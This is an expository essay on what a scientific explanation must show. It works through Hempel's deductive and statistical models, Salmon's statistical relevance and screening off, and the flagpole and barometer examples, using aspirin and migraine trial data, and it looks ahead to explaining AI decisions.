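# Dependence and causation as tests of a scientific explanation, from aspirin to AI decisions

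## What a scientific explanation has to show

A scientific explanation shows why something happens, and aspirin is a simple example. Injured or inflamed tissue produces prostaglandins, which make nerve endings more sensitive to pain. Aspirin blocks cyclooxygenase, an enzyme the body needs to make prostaglandins, so the body makes fewer of them and the same injury hurts less.

A scientific explanation has to do more than describe, predict or reassure. A description can be entirely true and explain nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a guidebook to birds, which may describe every feather correctly without explaining why a species looks or behaves as it does. Similarly, a patient who has taken aspirin forty times can predict the forty-first result with some confidence without knowing why the tablets work. The patient may also be completely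 satisfied by a story in which the tablet seeks out the sore spot, even though the story is false.

In *The Logic of Explanation*, the 1948 essay that started the modern debate, Hempel and Oppenheim described the aim of research as answering "why?" rather than only "what?". Philosophers have argued ever since about what an answer to "why?" adds. Most have looked for it in a relation between the facts, not in the listener's relief.

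### The parts of an explanation

Every explanation has an explanandum, the statement of what needs explaining, and an explanans, the statements offered to explain it. It also needs an explanatory relation, the link that makes the explanans explain the explanandum. In the aspirin example, the explanandum is "aspirin relieves pain". The explanans is that aspirin blocks the production of prostaglandins and that prostaglandins heighten pain. The first of these statements can be tested in the laboratory. In *Ascorbic acid enhances the inhibitory effect of aspirin on neuronal cyclooxygenase-2-mediated prostaglandin E2 production*, Candelario-Jalil, Akundi and colleagues (2006) studied the blocking in nerve cells. The explanatory relation is that the pain depends on the prostaglandins, so cutting their production reduces the pain.

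Writers on artificial intelligence have adopted this structure. *Dissecting scientific explanation in AI (sXAI)* (2021) requires the same three parts in explanations of medical AI systems, and criticizes the long-standing practice of presenting classifications as explanations. The criticism also applies outside AI. For example, "This is a tension headache" classifies the headache without explaining why it occurred.

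The claim that aspirin relieves pain because it has a pain-relieving power is true, and it entails that aspirin relieves pain. But it only restates the fact it is meant to explain. It identifies nothing in the tissue that a researcher could measure or alter, and it doesn't help answer further questions, such as whether another drug will work or what might stop aspirin from working. The prostaglandin explanation helps answer both. Unlike the restatement, it could also turn out to be false even if aspirin still relieved pain.

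An explanation can use the word "power" without having this fault. In *Empiricism and Scientific Methodology*, a chapter of *The Scientific Image* (1980), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen quotes Newton's admission that he had explained the motions of the heavens and the sea by the power of gravity but had found no cause for that power. Newton declined to invent one, and he ruled "occult qualities" out of experimental philosophy. He could stop there because, unlike someone who credits aspirin with a pain-relieving power, he had stated the laws by which gravity acts, and the tides and the moon's path follow from those laws.

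The answer is still useful for some questions. If we ask why one patient's headache went at noon, "she had taken aspirin, and aspirin relieves pain" tells us that the headache did not simply pass by itself. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* points out, a randomised trial can support a claim of this kind, that a drug causes recovery, without revealing how the drug works. Aspirin's effect on pain can therefore explain a recovery, but it can't explain why aspirin has that effect.

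### Objective dependence

An objective dependence is a relation that holds in the system whether or not anyone knows of it or finds it satisfying. The philosopher of science Wesley Salmon, in *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*, recalls that many people who attended the 1976 American Legion convention in Philadelphia fell ill afterward at nearly the same time. Nobody could explain the outbreak until researchers identified the *Legionella* bacillus and traced its source. The illness depended on the bacillus even during the months when every available explanation was wrong.

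An explanation must be objective in the sense that satisfying the person who receives it does not make it correct. It can still refer to what people think or expect. If a patient feels better partly because she expects to, the outcome depends partly on her expectation, and a good explanation will mention it.

Dependence can be inferential or causal. Inferential dependence means that the explanandum follows from the explanans, with certainty or with a stated probability. Causal dependence means that the outcome would change under some intervention on the cited factor, where an intervention is a change that sets this one factor and affects the outcome only through it. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003) use causal dependence as their guide. On their view, an explanation shows how the system would behave under various other conditions.

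Valid inference and causal dependence often occur together, but either can occur alone. The body turns aspirin into salicylate, so a laboratory that finds salicylate from the drug in a patient's blood can infer that she swallowed aspirin. But the salicylate does not explain why she swallowed it, and clearing the salicylate from her blood would not change the fact that she did. Conversely, a drug that helps one patient in ten can cause that patient's relief even though no doctor could have inferred beforehand that she would benefit. Validity is objective, since whether a conclusion follows does not depend on the audience. But it is a relation between statements and does not guarantee a matching dependence in the system. Friedman (1974) remarks that even defenders of explanation by deduction readily admit that deducing one description from another is not enough to explain it.

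### An argument, or a pattern in the world

Philosophers also disagree about the related question of what an explanation is. Salmon distinguishes two main answers, building on a contrast that Alberto Coffa drew in 1977. On the epistemic conception, an explanation is an argument that, given certain facts and laws, the outcome was to be expected. On the ontic conception, explaining an outcome means fitting it into a pattern, usually a causal one, that exists in the world independently of us. Coffa went further and held that the explanation of an event is whatever produced it, and that our sentences only report it. For him, the explanation of the relief is the blocked enzyme itself, which existed before any chemist described it.

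Carl Hempel, who did more than anyone to develop the epistemic conception, stated both conceptions in his 1965 essay. Early in the essay, he describes an explanation as an argument that the phenomenon "was to be expected". By the end, he says that explanation shows how phenomena "fit into a nomic nexus", a network of laws. Salmon suspects that Hempel never noticed the difference.

If nothing happened by chance, it would hardly matter whether an explanation had to show what caused an event or show that the event was to be expected, because one could in principle deduce the event from its causes. But when chance is involved, an event can have causes and still be improbable. Salmon reports Peter Railton's argument about radioactive decay. Physicists know the statistical law for such decays, yet a particular atom may be very unlikely to decay within a given minute. If it does decay, Hempel would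 refuse to call an account of the event an explanation, because nobody should have expected it. Railton and Salmon accept the account because it correctly describes the pattern to which the event belongs. Their view seems better, since on Hempel's we could explain a drug's successes only when it works for most people.

The ontic conception also has a weakness, which AI makes easy to see. Carl Craver, one of its defenders, holds that explanations in this sense simply exist and are neither right nor wrong. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, object that every neural network (a program that learns its task from examples) would then have an objective explanation merely because it exists. That would not help a doctor who wants to know why the program flagged a scan. Erasmus and his colleagues prefer to assess what Craver calls explanatory texts, the accounts that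 people actually give, by whether they map accurately onto the world. This is surely the workable approach for anyone who has to judge an explanation, because they are judging a set of statements, and the dependence those statements report has to be found in the system.

### Asking the question as a contrast

Someone who asks "Why did the headache go?" may want to know why it went rather than stayed, or why aspirin relieves pain more than a sugar pill does. The passing of time or the patient's confidence in her doctor may be part of the answer to the first question. Neither explains the difference between the treatments, provided that nobody knows who got which pill, because time passes for both the aspirin and sugar-pill groups and both have the same reason to hope. Only something that differs between the tablets can account for the difference in pain, and aspirin's effect on prostaglandins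 is a candidate.

Van Fraassen gave this idea an exact form, which Salmon sets out. A why-question is a triple, Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩. P is the topic, the fact that needs explaining. X is the contrast class, a list of alternatives that includes P. R is the relevance relation, the kind of link the questioner wants between the answer and the topic, often that of cause to effect. The full form of an answer is "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". It counts as an answer only if A and P are true, every other member of X is false, and A stands in the relation R to P and X.

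For the sugar pill, P is "aspirin relieves pain more than a sugar pill does", and the rest of X consists of the alternatives, that aspirin relieves pain equally well or less well. Asking the question assumes that P is true. If a trial finds the two pills equal, P is false and the question does not arise, so the right response is to correct the questioner. Many bad explanations are given without first checking that P is true.

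### Whether context decides what explains

Nearly everyone accepts that context selects the contrast class. Van Fraassen argues that explanation is a relation between theory, fact and context, and that context also supplies the relevance relation R. In *Empiricism and Scientific Methodology* he calls the term "explains" radically context-dependent and treats explanatory power as a pragmatic virtue, one that concerns a theory's usefulness to people and is not a separate sign that the theory is true.

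Van Fraassen's best-known argument is a story about a tower. Ordinarily, the height of a tower explains the length of its shadow. In the story, the owner built the tower to that height so that its shadow would reach the spot where he had once killed a servant girl, so the length of the shadow seems to explain the height. Van Fraassen suggests that the direction of explanation changes with the context. Salmon replies, convincingly, that the owner's wish for such a shadow, which he had before he built anything, explains the height. The cause still comes before the effect, and only the question has changed, from why the shadow is that long to why the tower is that tall.

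Salmon and Philip Kitcher found a deeper problem in 1987. Van Fraassen's formal definition puts no restriction on the relevance relation R. In logic, a relation is just a set of ordered pairs, so one can take any truth, such as that Mars has two moons, and define an R that links only that truth to the headache going away. "Because Mars has two moons" then meets every condition for an answer. Their other example is an astrologer who explains the date of President Kennedy's death by the sky at his birth. Van Fraassen grades answers by how probable they are, how strongly they favour the topic over its alternatives, and how they compare with rival answers. The astrologer's answer gets top marks on all three, because the records of the sky are excellent, the astrologer's theory makes that date almost certain, and nothing else could matter more according to that theory.

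Van Fraassen's defenders can answer that a scientific context admits only relations that current science accepts, which excludes astral influence. This blocks the astrologer, but as the Stanford entry on scientific explanation observes, the account then offers little guidance where it is most needed, when scientists agree that a model is true but dispute whether it explains. His defenders can reply that no rival has produced a satisfactory general relation either. That is fair, and it shows that the problem is hard, but it doesn't show that an audience's interests could solve it.

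The same entry rightly holds that dependence can be objective even though different people want different things explained. To challenge that objectivity, an argument would have to show that whether a proposed explanation succeeds still varies with someone's interests after we have fully specified what is to be explained. It is hard to see how such an argument could work in the aspirin case. A chemist, a patient and a health minister will ask different questions about the drug, but once they all ask why it works better than a sugar pill, whether prostaglandins make the difference doesn't depend on who is asking.

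*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) models explanation as a conversation between a speaker and a listener with limited knowledge. Bob asks Alice why she is so tanned, and she says that she was just in Rome. The answer works if Bob can infer that she spent time in the sun there. If he already knew about the trip, or knows that it rained in Rome all week, he will still wonder why she is tanned. The listener's knowledge therefore affects which answer is worth giving, but the model keeps the meaning of "because" fixed. "P because A" is true only if A was actually a cause of P.

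Peter Achinstein conjectures that any universal set of objective criteria for a good explanation will have counterexamples, because what makes an explanation good depends partly on what its audience wants, such as an account at the level of atoms. The Stanford entry suggests another reading, in which the local facts of the case, rather than anyone's interests, determine which level matters. Either way, it would be rash to treat a list of general checks as a guarantee that an explanation is good, though such checks are more useful for catching failures.

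Once we state the fact to be explained as a contrast (why one thing happened rather than another), the first check is whether it follows from the explanation, with certainty or with a stated probability. Hempel's conditions make this check exact by requiring true premises that include a law. An explanation can pass and still cite irrelevant facts or derive a cause from its effect, so the second check is whether the cited facts are relevant and the explanation runs from cause to effect. The third is whether changing the cited factor would change the outcome, which experiments can test for aspirin. The same checks apply to AI decisions, once we have decided exactly what needs explaining. This report applies them first to explanations that cite a model's inputs, then to those that cite its internal workings or that the model gives in its own words. If no explanation passes, someone still has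 to decide whether to rely on the AI's decision without one.

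## Checking that the outcome follows from the stated facts

An explanation passes the first check if the stated facts imply the outcome, or at least make it likely. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, begin with the example of a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops a little at first because the heat reaches the glass first and widens the tube. It then rises because the heat reaches the mercury, which expands much more than glass does. Anyone who knew how glass and mercury respond to heat, and how this thermometer was built, could have deduced both the drop and the rise.

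### The four conditions

A deductive-nomological (DN) explanation has the same form as the account of the thermometer. "Nomological" means roughly "lawful". Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions for one:

1. The explanandum follows deductively from the explanans.
2. The explanans contains at least one general law, and the deduction needs it.
3. The explanans has empirical content, so an experiment or observation could in principle test it.
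4. The statements in the explanans are true.

The second condition is needed because a deduction can be valid without explaining anything. Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, gives the example of soap bubbles that grew and then shrank under a washed glass. "The bubbles grew and then shrank" entails "the bubbles grew", but it doesn't explain why they grew. A true generalisation can also fail to explain. Suppose that every member of the Greenbury School Board for 1964 is bald. This doesn't explain why Harry Smith, a member, is bald, because joining the board would not have made a man with a full head of hair lose it. A law, unlike this generalisation, also covers cases that never occurred. For example, the gas in an unheated cylinder of oxygen would have expanded if someone had heated it at constant pressure.

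The third condition follows from the first, since an explanans that entails an observable outcome can be tested by checking for that outcome. Hempel and Oppenheim list it separately because people offer explanations that violate it.

They also considered replacing the fourth condition with a weaker one, that the evidence strongly supports the explanans. But then an account could be a correct explanation in one decade and stop being one in the next merely because new evidence came in. They preferred to say that it had never been correct, although people once had good reason to believe it. The story of the tablet that seeks out the sore spot fails only the fourth condition, because it is false. If every such tablet found the sore spot and soothed it, relief would follow, and a laboratory could look for the tablet.

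Someone can meet these conditions and still deduce a cause from its effect, such as a flagpole's height from its shadow, so a second check is necessary.

### Why the conditions leave out causes

Hempel deliberately left the word "cause" out of the conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he and other early defenders of the model thought that "cause", "law" and "explanation" were related and unclear notions, and that defining one by another would be circular. On their view, which goes back to David Hume, we can observe a headache fading after aspirin, but we never observe the aspirin causing it to fade. They therefore treated a causal claim as a claim about a regularity, namely that in circumstances of this kind, an event like the second always follows an event like the first.

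Hempel requires an explanation to show that the event was to be expected, rather than to identify its causes. By this he means that someone who had known the explanans in time could have predicted the event, with certainty or at least with reasonable probability, even if no one actually expected it.

Michael Scriven objected to Hempel's account with the case of a collapsed bridge. Investigators rule out an excessive load and outside damage, find signs of metal fatigue, and conclude that fatigue brought the bridge down. But their only evidence that the fatigue was severe enough is that the bridge fell, so they could not have predicted the fall. Hempel accepts such explanations and calls them "self-evidencing". The reasoning is not circular, because the collapse is evidence for a premise and not a premise itself. He concedes that the premise may have weak support when the collapse is the only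 evidence for it. That is a reason to ask for independent evidence, such as a laboratory test of the metal.

Hempel probably did not escape the circle. He separates laws from coincidences partly by asking what would have happened in other cases, and that notion is unclear in much the same way as the notion of a cause. His model therefore moves the difficulty about causes into the notion of a law without removing it. Hempel saw this, and called the problem of defining a law "highly recalcitrant".

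### The aspirin explanation as a deduction

Suppose that Anna has a headache at noon, takes aspirin, and feels better by two o'clock. The explanation from prostaglandins looks like this as a DN argument:

1. Law: aspirin that reaches a tissue blocks cyclooxygenase there.
2. Law: a tissue makes fewer prostaglandins when aspirin blocks its cyclooxygenase.
3. Law: a painful tissue hurts less when it makes fewer prostaglandins.
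4. Fact: Anna had a headache at noon and swallowed an aspirin tablet.
5. Conclusion: Anna's headache had eased by two o'clock.

The conclusion doesn't follow. By premise 4, the aspirin is in Anna's stomach, but premise 1 concerns aspirin that has reached the tissue, and she may absorb it slowly or vomit it up. The tablet may also contain too little aspirin to block much of the enzyme. Even if her prostaglandins fall, part of her pain may come from something else, such as a damaged nerve. No premise gives a rate, so we can't infer "by two o'clock".

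We can close these gaps by adding premises about the dose, the absorption, the source of the pain and the time each step takes, all of which a doctor could test. Hempel compares a causal claim with unstated conditions to a note saying that a treasure is hidden somewhere, which becomes more useful as the location narrows. A single premise that "conditions were suitable" would also close the gaps. But if "suitable" only means "such that aspirin works", we are again explaining the relief by a pain-relieving power. The argument is then valid because it assumes its conclusion, and no trial could count against the added premise.

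Premises 1 to 3 are not strict laws either. Premise 1 comes closest, because it describes what a drug does to an enzyme, but how much the drug blocks the enzyme depends on the drug's concentration. Premise 3 is the weakest, since pain has many sources. If all three held without exception, everyone whose painful tissue receives aspirin would hurt less, but some people don't. At least one premise read that way must therefore be false, so the explanation fails the fourth condition. If we insert "usually" to make the premises true, the conclusion no longer follows deductively, and the explanation fails the first condition instead.

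### Whether biology has laws

Much of biology is in the same position. Under Mendel's law of segregation, each of a parent's two forms of a gene has an even chance of ending up in a given sperm or egg cell. Evolutionary biologists use this law constantly, but it has exceptions, such as meiotic drive, in which one form ends up in more than half of those cells. Other generalisations in biology hold only within narrow limits or have no place in a wider theory.

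The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two responses. James Woodward argued in 2000 that such generalisations meet too few of the usual criteria to count as laws but can still explain, so explanations should not be required to include a law. Sandra Mitchell emphasised different criteria in 1997 and concluded that the generalisations are laws, which is consistent with keeping the requirement. The dispute is hard to settle because philosophers do not agree on what a law is.

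We can judge the aspirin explanation without settling that question. The school board generalisation failed because the baldness of the members gave us no reason to think that anyone else who joined would be bald. Premise 1 is much better because we can use it to draw conclusions about patients who have not yet taken the drug. The useful question is how far beyond the observed cases a generalisation holds, and whether the case at hand falls within that range. Woodward and Mitchell could both accept this.

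### The spilled ink

Scriven went further and argued that we can explain an event without being able to state a law. If you reach for a dictionary and your knee knocks the table, tipping an ink bottle onto the carpet, you know why the carpet is stained. Scriven says a cave-man would know it just as surely, though neither of you could state a true universal law about knees, tables and ink. Adding "if you knock it hard enough" doesn't help, because "hard enough" just means hard enough to spill the ink. Anna is in a similar position when she says "it was the aspirin".

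Hempel replies that anyone who explains the stain by the knock is claiming that circumstances of this kind generally produce such a result, not only that the stain came after the knock. That amounts to claiming that some law holds, even if nobody can state it. The law may be roughly that whenever a knee strikes a table with an inkwell on it, and certain further conditions hold, the inkwell tips over.

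He also doubts the cave-man's certainty. If the cave-man assumes that any opaque liquid will stain any cloth, he will wrongly expect mercury to stain a carpet and ink to stain a fabric treated to resist it. An explanation that rests on that assumption is false. How precise the law must be depends on what needs explaining. Simple mechanics can account for ink running out of an open bottle that has fallen over. Nobody can deduce the exact shape of the stain, but the explanation doesn't claim to cover that.

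Hempel says that the claim that a treatment helped one patient needs support from similar results in similar cases, because otherwise the improvement may be a coincidence. Headaches often go away by themselves, so Anna's confidence that the aspirin helped has little support until we know what happens to other people who take aspirin and to people who don't.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a harder objection. An explanation is supposed to give understanding, yet many people who understand the ink story don't know the law behind it, and some lack the concept of a law, so it is unclear how the law could contribute to their understanding. Hempel gives a partial answer with the case of a gardener who accurately judges the area of a round flower bed but can't define the area of a circle. The definition still applies to what she judges. The case shows that people can make sound causal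 judgements without knowing the laws those judgements imply, but it doesn't show that the laws make their explanations explanatory. We can therefore agree with Scriven about what a speaker has to know and still follow Hempel in asking what general claim the speaker is committed to.

### When the outcome is only probable

Hempel had a second model for cases in which the best available law contains a "usually". In his example, John Jones recovers from a streptococcal infection after treatment with penicillin. Write S for having the infection, P for receiving penicillin and R for recovering. The inductive-statistical explanation is then:

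1. Statistical law: p(R, S·P), the probability of recovery among infected patients who receive penicillin, is close to 1.
2. Fact: Jones had the infection and received penicillin.
3. Conclusion, which the premises make practically certain: Jones recovered.

"Practically certain" describes how strongly the premises support the conclusion. It is not part of the conclusion, since Jones either recovered or he didn't. Hempel requires strong support because otherwise the premises wouldn't show that the recovery was to be expected.

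Statistical arguments have a weakness: two of them can reach contradictory conclusions from true premises, which deductions can never do. Suppose that Jones's bacteria belong to a penicillin-resistant strain, and that hardly anyone with this strain recovers after taking the drug. We can then argue, from equally true premises, that Jones was practically certain not to recover, so we would have an explanation whether he recovered or not.

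Hempel deals with this through a requirement of maximal specificity. Suppose an explanation puts a case in class F and gives the outcome G the probability r. If accepted knowledge also puts the case in a narrower class F₁, the probability of G within F₁ must also be r. Once the laboratory has identified the resistant strain, we can no longer cite the recovery rate for streptococcal infections in general. We may ignore details that leave the probability unchanged, such as the temperature of a radioactive sample when explaining its decay. Hempel excludes classes like "treated patients who recovered", where the probability of recovery is 1 by definition.

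Under the requirement of maximal specificity, the explanation of Jones's recovery can be acceptable on Monday and unacceptable on Tuesday, when the laboratory report arrives, even though his bacteria have not changed. Hempel and Oppenheim required true premises to prevent this kind of reversal, but here it happens while the premises stay true. The requirement is a good guide to which facts to look for, but an explanation can meet it and still miss a fact on which the outcome depends.

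### What headache trials do to the high-probability condition

Aspirin gives a clear test of Hempel's demand for a high probability. In their 2013 Cochrane review of aspirin for acute migraine, Kirthi, Derry and Moore pooled trials in which patients with moderate or severe pain took a single 1000 mg dose of aspirin or a placebo. Two hours later, about 24% of the aspirin patients had no pain, compared with about 11% of the placebo patients. About 52% of the aspirin patients had at most mild pain, compared with about 32% of the placebo patients.

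On these figures, a patient who takes aspirin for a migraine will probably still be in some pain after two hours. If she is pain-free, we cannot explain this by the aspirin under the inductive-statistical model. Yet aspirin more than doubled the proportion of pain-free patients, and the difference between the groups implies that at least 13 or so in every hundred were pain-free because of it. The model's condition fails for all of these patients.

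If we count mild pain as success, the figure rises to just over half, which is still far from "close to 1". A more generous scale might raise it further. It would be strange if aspirin's ability to explain a patient's relief depended on how the researchers defined success.

Hempel's defenders could point out that aspirin may nearly always work in some narrower class of people, perhaps those who take it early in an attack. But the trial results don't require such a class to exist, and a doctor who credits the aspirin isn't claiming to have found one. Salmon accepts explanations of improbable events and holds that what matters is getting the probabilities right.

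The model works better for groups. Suppose that 100 people take aspirin, 100 take a placebo, and the rates of 24% and 11% hold. There is then a probability of about 99% that more people will become pain-free in the aspirin group. These facts therefore meet Hempel's condition for explaining why more people became pain-free on aspirin, but not for explaining why Anna became pain-free. Hempel treats the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid similarly. Einstein's law doesn't determine how far a small sample of particles will travel, but it makes their average displacement highly likely to be close to the predicted value.

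### Syphilis and paresis

Scriven had already used a medical case to argue that we can explain an outcome we would not have expected. Paresis, a brain disease that causes paralysis and dementia, develops only in people who have had syphilis. But few people with syphilis develop it, so a doctor who knows only that a patient has syphilis should predict that the patient won't get paresis. If the patient does get it, Scriven says, we can still explain it by the syphilis.

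Hempel answers that a necessary condition does not, in general, explain what it makes possible. Only people with tickets can win the Irish sweepstakes, but buying a ticket doesn't explain why a man won. He then uses skin cancer to show what a fuller explanation would contain. Strong ultraviolet light gives some people skin cancer and leaves many others unharmed. If a person develops cancer after such exposure, we may infer that he was sensitive to radiation. The exposure, the sensitivity and a law about sensitive people together entail that he develops it. This is another self-evidencing explanation, and the example suggests that some people with syphilis are susceptible to paresis in a way others are not.

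Scriven and Hempel seem to be answering different questions. Syphilis explains why this patient has paresis when his uninfected neighbour doesn't, but not why he has it when most other people with syphilis don't. To explain that, we need something like Hempel's hidden susceptibility. Hempel is right that the first answer leaves the second question open, but it is still an explanation.

If "susceptible" just means "develops paresis after syphilis", appealing to susceptibility only repeats the premise about suitable conditions. Hempel notes that someone might find an independent test for radiation sensitivity that could identify sensitive people before they fell ill. Until such a test exists, the susceptibility is a hypothesis for research. There may also be no hidden factor to find, as physicists believe is the case for the decay of a single atom.

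### How a failure shows

You can find a gap in an explanation by accepting every statement in the explanans and trying to describe a case where the outcome doesn't happen. Hempel and Oppenheim consider the claim that a car overturned because a tyre burst at high speed. It's easy to imagine a tyre bursting at that speed and the car staying upright, so the explanans must be missing something about the road, the steering or the load. A gap is harmless if anyone could fill it, as with the facts about solubility missing from "The sugar disappeared because I put it in hot tea."

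An explanation is vague if the same words would have fit the opposite outcome equally well. Suppose someone says that aspirin relieves a headache by restoring the body's balance. They could have said the same if the headache had grown worse for an hour. Hempel and Oppenheim are similarly wary of attributing peculiarities in an artist's work to a neurosis. They allow that this may point to a correlation worth studying, but in general nobody could have predicted the peculiarities from the diagnosis.

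One sign that a claim is untestable is that its defender can't name a result that would make them withdraw it. "Aspirin worked for Anna because she is a responder" is testable if a blood test can identify responders before they take the drug. If the only way to identify a responder is to see whether the headache goes, then every recovery counts as confirmation, and any patient who doesn't recover is classed as a non-responder.

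## Checking that the stated facts are relevant and point the right way

An argument can meet all of Hempel's conditions without explaining anything. The best-known example, from the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger, is a flagpole and its shadow. If a pole of height h stands on level ground and the sun is at an angle θ above the horizon, the shadow has length s = h / tan θ, because light travels in straight lines. When the sun is at 30 degrees, a pole 10 metres high casts a shadow of about 17.3 metres. The height, the angle and the law about light explain the length of the shadow.

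The same equation gives h = s × tan θ. From the 17.3-metre shadow, the angle and the law, we can deduce that the pole is 10 metres high. This deduction is as valid as the first, and its premises are as true, but nobody would say that the pole is 10 metres high because of its shadow. Salmon gives the natural reason in *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, which is that the pole causes the shadow and not the reverse.

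### Why time order is not enough

One possible repair is to require that the explanatory facts come before the outcome. This would exclude another standard example, in which an astronomer deduces a lunar eclipse from the positions of the earth, sun and moon at a later time. Hempel considered such a rule but decided against it.

A rule based on time order would not have been enough anyway. A pendulum on a one-metre string has a period of about two seconds, which is the time it takes to swing out and back. Bromberger noticed that we can deduce the length from the period as easily as the period from the length. The pendulum has both properties at once, so time order can't tell us which explains the other.

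Bromberger tried to distinguish an explanation from its reverse using statements containing "unless". No pendulum near the earth's surface has a two-second period unless its string is about a metre long. The reversed statement is false, because a pendulum with a metre-long string can hang still. Similarly, a flagpole keeps its height at night, when it has no shadow. According to Salmon, Paul Teller showed in 1974 that Bromberger's full theory fails even for the cases it was meant to cover. Bromberger's observation is still a useful clue, because an explanation may be backwards if the outcome can be present without the fact that supposedly explains it.

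### Irrelevant premises

An argument can also run in the right direction and cite something that has nothing to do with the outcome. Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, gives this one:

1. Law: every man who regularly takes birth-control pills avoids pregnancy.
2. Fact: John Jones is a man who has regularly taken his wife's birth-control pills.
3. Conclusion: John Jones has avoided pregnancy.

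Henry Kyburg had earlier given a similar example, in which someone casts a dissolving spell on a sample of table salt and the salt dissolves in water. All salt under such a spell dissolves in water, so we can deduce that this sample would.

Hempel requires that the conclusion not follow without the law, and both arguments meet this requirement. Without premise 1, nothing about Jones's pregnancy follows from premise 2. The fault appears only when we remove the pills from both premises at once. "No man becomes pregnant" and "Jones is a man" still lead to the same conclusion.

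Premise 1 covers cases that never occurred, as a law should. For example, if Jones's brother had taken the pills, he wouldn't have become pregnant either. A defender of Hempel could still deny that premise 1 is a law, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says this requires a principled reason, which is hard to find without an agreed account of laws.

The same fault occurs in statistical explanations. Suppose Jones takes vitamin C for a cold and recovers within a week. Almost all colds clear up within a week of taking vitamin C, so his recovery was to be expected. But almost all do so without it too, and Salmon understood from controlled tests that vitamin C made no difference to the rate. Hempel's requirement of maximal specificity doesn't exclude this argument, because it is meant to stop us from leaving out a fact that changes the probability. *Scientific Explanation and Natural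 Language* (Valentino and Freitas, 2022) makes the general point that Hempel's models require an explanation to include every relevant premise but don't require it to exclude irrelevant ones.

Salmon concluded that explanations aren't arguments. An argument only has to give us reason to believe its conclusion, so an irrelevant premise does it no harm, but the same premise badly damages an explanation because it leads us to credit the outcome to the wrong thing. Someone who accepted the explanation of Jones's case, for example, might advise him to keep taking the pills.

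### Statistical relevance

Salmon's replacement for Hempel's account begins with a comparison of probabilities. Write P(B | A) for the probability of B among members of a class A, and P(B | A.C) for its probability among members of A that also have the property C. C is statistically relevant to B within A if and only if

P(B | A.C) ≠ P(B | A).

Birth control pills are irrelevant to pregnancy among men, whose probability of pregnancy is zero with or without them, but relevant among women. Aspirin is likewise relevant to relief from migraine pain, because a higher proportion of patients in the pooled trials became pain-free with aspirin than with a placebo. Salmon can therefore use the drug to explain a patient's relief, which Hempel could not do because he required an explanation to make the outcome highly probable.

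On the statistical-relevance model, a why-question has the form "Why does this member of A have B?" A full answer has three parts: the probability of B in A as a whole, a division of A into groups with the probability of B in each, and this member's group. The division must be homogeneous, meaning that no further property would change the probability of B within any group. Suppose that half the patients in a migraine trial took aspirin and the rates matched those in the pooled trials. The explanation of one patient's relief would then be that 17.5% of all the patients became pain-free, 24% with aspirin and 11% without it, and that she took aspirin.

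That division is almost certainly not homogeneous, since the severity of an attack presumably matters too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, probably no explanation in medicine or social science meets the homogeneity condition. If the condition is applied strictly, quantum mechanics might be the only source of successful statistical explanations. It is more sensible to treat homogeneity as a goal, so that finding another relevant factor improves the explanation.

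Many people also find it hard to accept that, on this model, the same three-part answer explains why one patient on aspirin became pain-free and why the next one didn't. Salmon accepts this, arguing that if nothing else affects the outcome, the answer leaves nothing out in either case. James Woodward proposed in 1989 that statistical theories explain the probabilities themselves and not single outcomes. On his view, the trial figures would help explain why relief is more common with aspirin, but not why one patient got relief. This avoids the odd consequence, but it gives up on explaining individual outcomes, which patients do ask about.

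### The barometer and the storm

A sudden fall in the barometer is a good sign that a storm is coming, but it doesn't explain the storm, because low atmospheric pressure produces both. This looks like a problem for Salmon's account, because the fall is statistically relevant to the storm.

An invented record covers 1,000 days. Pressure is low on 200 of them, and storms occur on 160 of those. Storms also occur on 40 of the other 800 days. The barometer falls on 180 of the low-pressure days and on 40 of the others. Within each group, storms are equally common whether or not the barometer falls.

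| Kind of day | Days | Storms | Chance of a storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low pressure, barometer falls | 180 | 144 | 0.80 |
| Low pressure, barometer doesn't fall | 20 | 16 | 0.80 |
| Pressure not low, barometer falls | 40 | 2 | 0.05 |
| Pressure not low, barometer doesn't fall | 760 | 38 | 0.05 |

Storms occur on 200 of 1,000 days, so the chance of a storm on any given day is 0.20. The barometer falls on 220 days, and 146 of them have storms, a chance of about 0.66. Someone who can see only the barometer should therefore take its fall seriously. But for someone who already knows whether the pressure is low, the chance of a storm is 0.80 if it is and 0.05 if it isn't, whatever the barometer does.

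Salmon borrowed a term for this from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. D screens off C from B within the class A if and only if

P(B | A.C.D) = P(B | A.D) ≠ P(B | A.C).

Here A is the class of days, B is a storm, C is a fall in the barometer and D is low pressure. The first two probabilities are both 0.80 and the third is about 0.66, so low pressure screens off the barometer from storms. The barometer doesn't screen off the pressure from storms, because among the 220 days when the barometer falls, the chance of a storm is 0.80 if the pressure is low and 0.05 if it isn't.

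Salmon's rule is that a factor loses its explanatory value once another factor screens it off. He also applied the rule to measles, where the virus is a better explanation than the spots, which are a symptom. He would let a symptom count as an explanation until we know that it is only a symptom. He notes that a barometer can also mislead, because it may be faulty, the house may be tightly sealed, or graduate students may be playing a joke on its owner.

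The test works only if we have recorded the right factor in enough detail. Suppose the 200 low-pressure days are of two kinds. On 100 of them the pressure is very low, the barometer always falls, and there are 95 storms. On the other 100 the pressure is slightly low, the barometer falls on 80, and there are 65 storms. Storms on these slightly low days are equally common whether or not the barometer falls. If we recorded only "low" for all 200 days, the chance of a storm is about 0.82 when the barometer falls and 0.65 when it doesn't. The barometer then seems relevant to storms even after we account for pressure, but only because it indicates how low the pressure is.

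### Why the statistics leave direction open

In 1971 Salmon hoped that screening off would do the work of causation, so that he wouldn't need a separate notion of cause. But different causal stories can fit the same statistics. The table above fits at least three:

1. Low pressure makes the barometer fall and also brings storms.
2. The fall of the barometer lowers the pressure, and low pressure brings storms. The pressure is low on 180 of the 220 days when the barometer falls, and on 20 of the other 780.
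3. Storms lower the pressure, and low pressure makes the barometer fall. The pressure is low on 160 of the 200 stormy days, and on 40 of the other 800.

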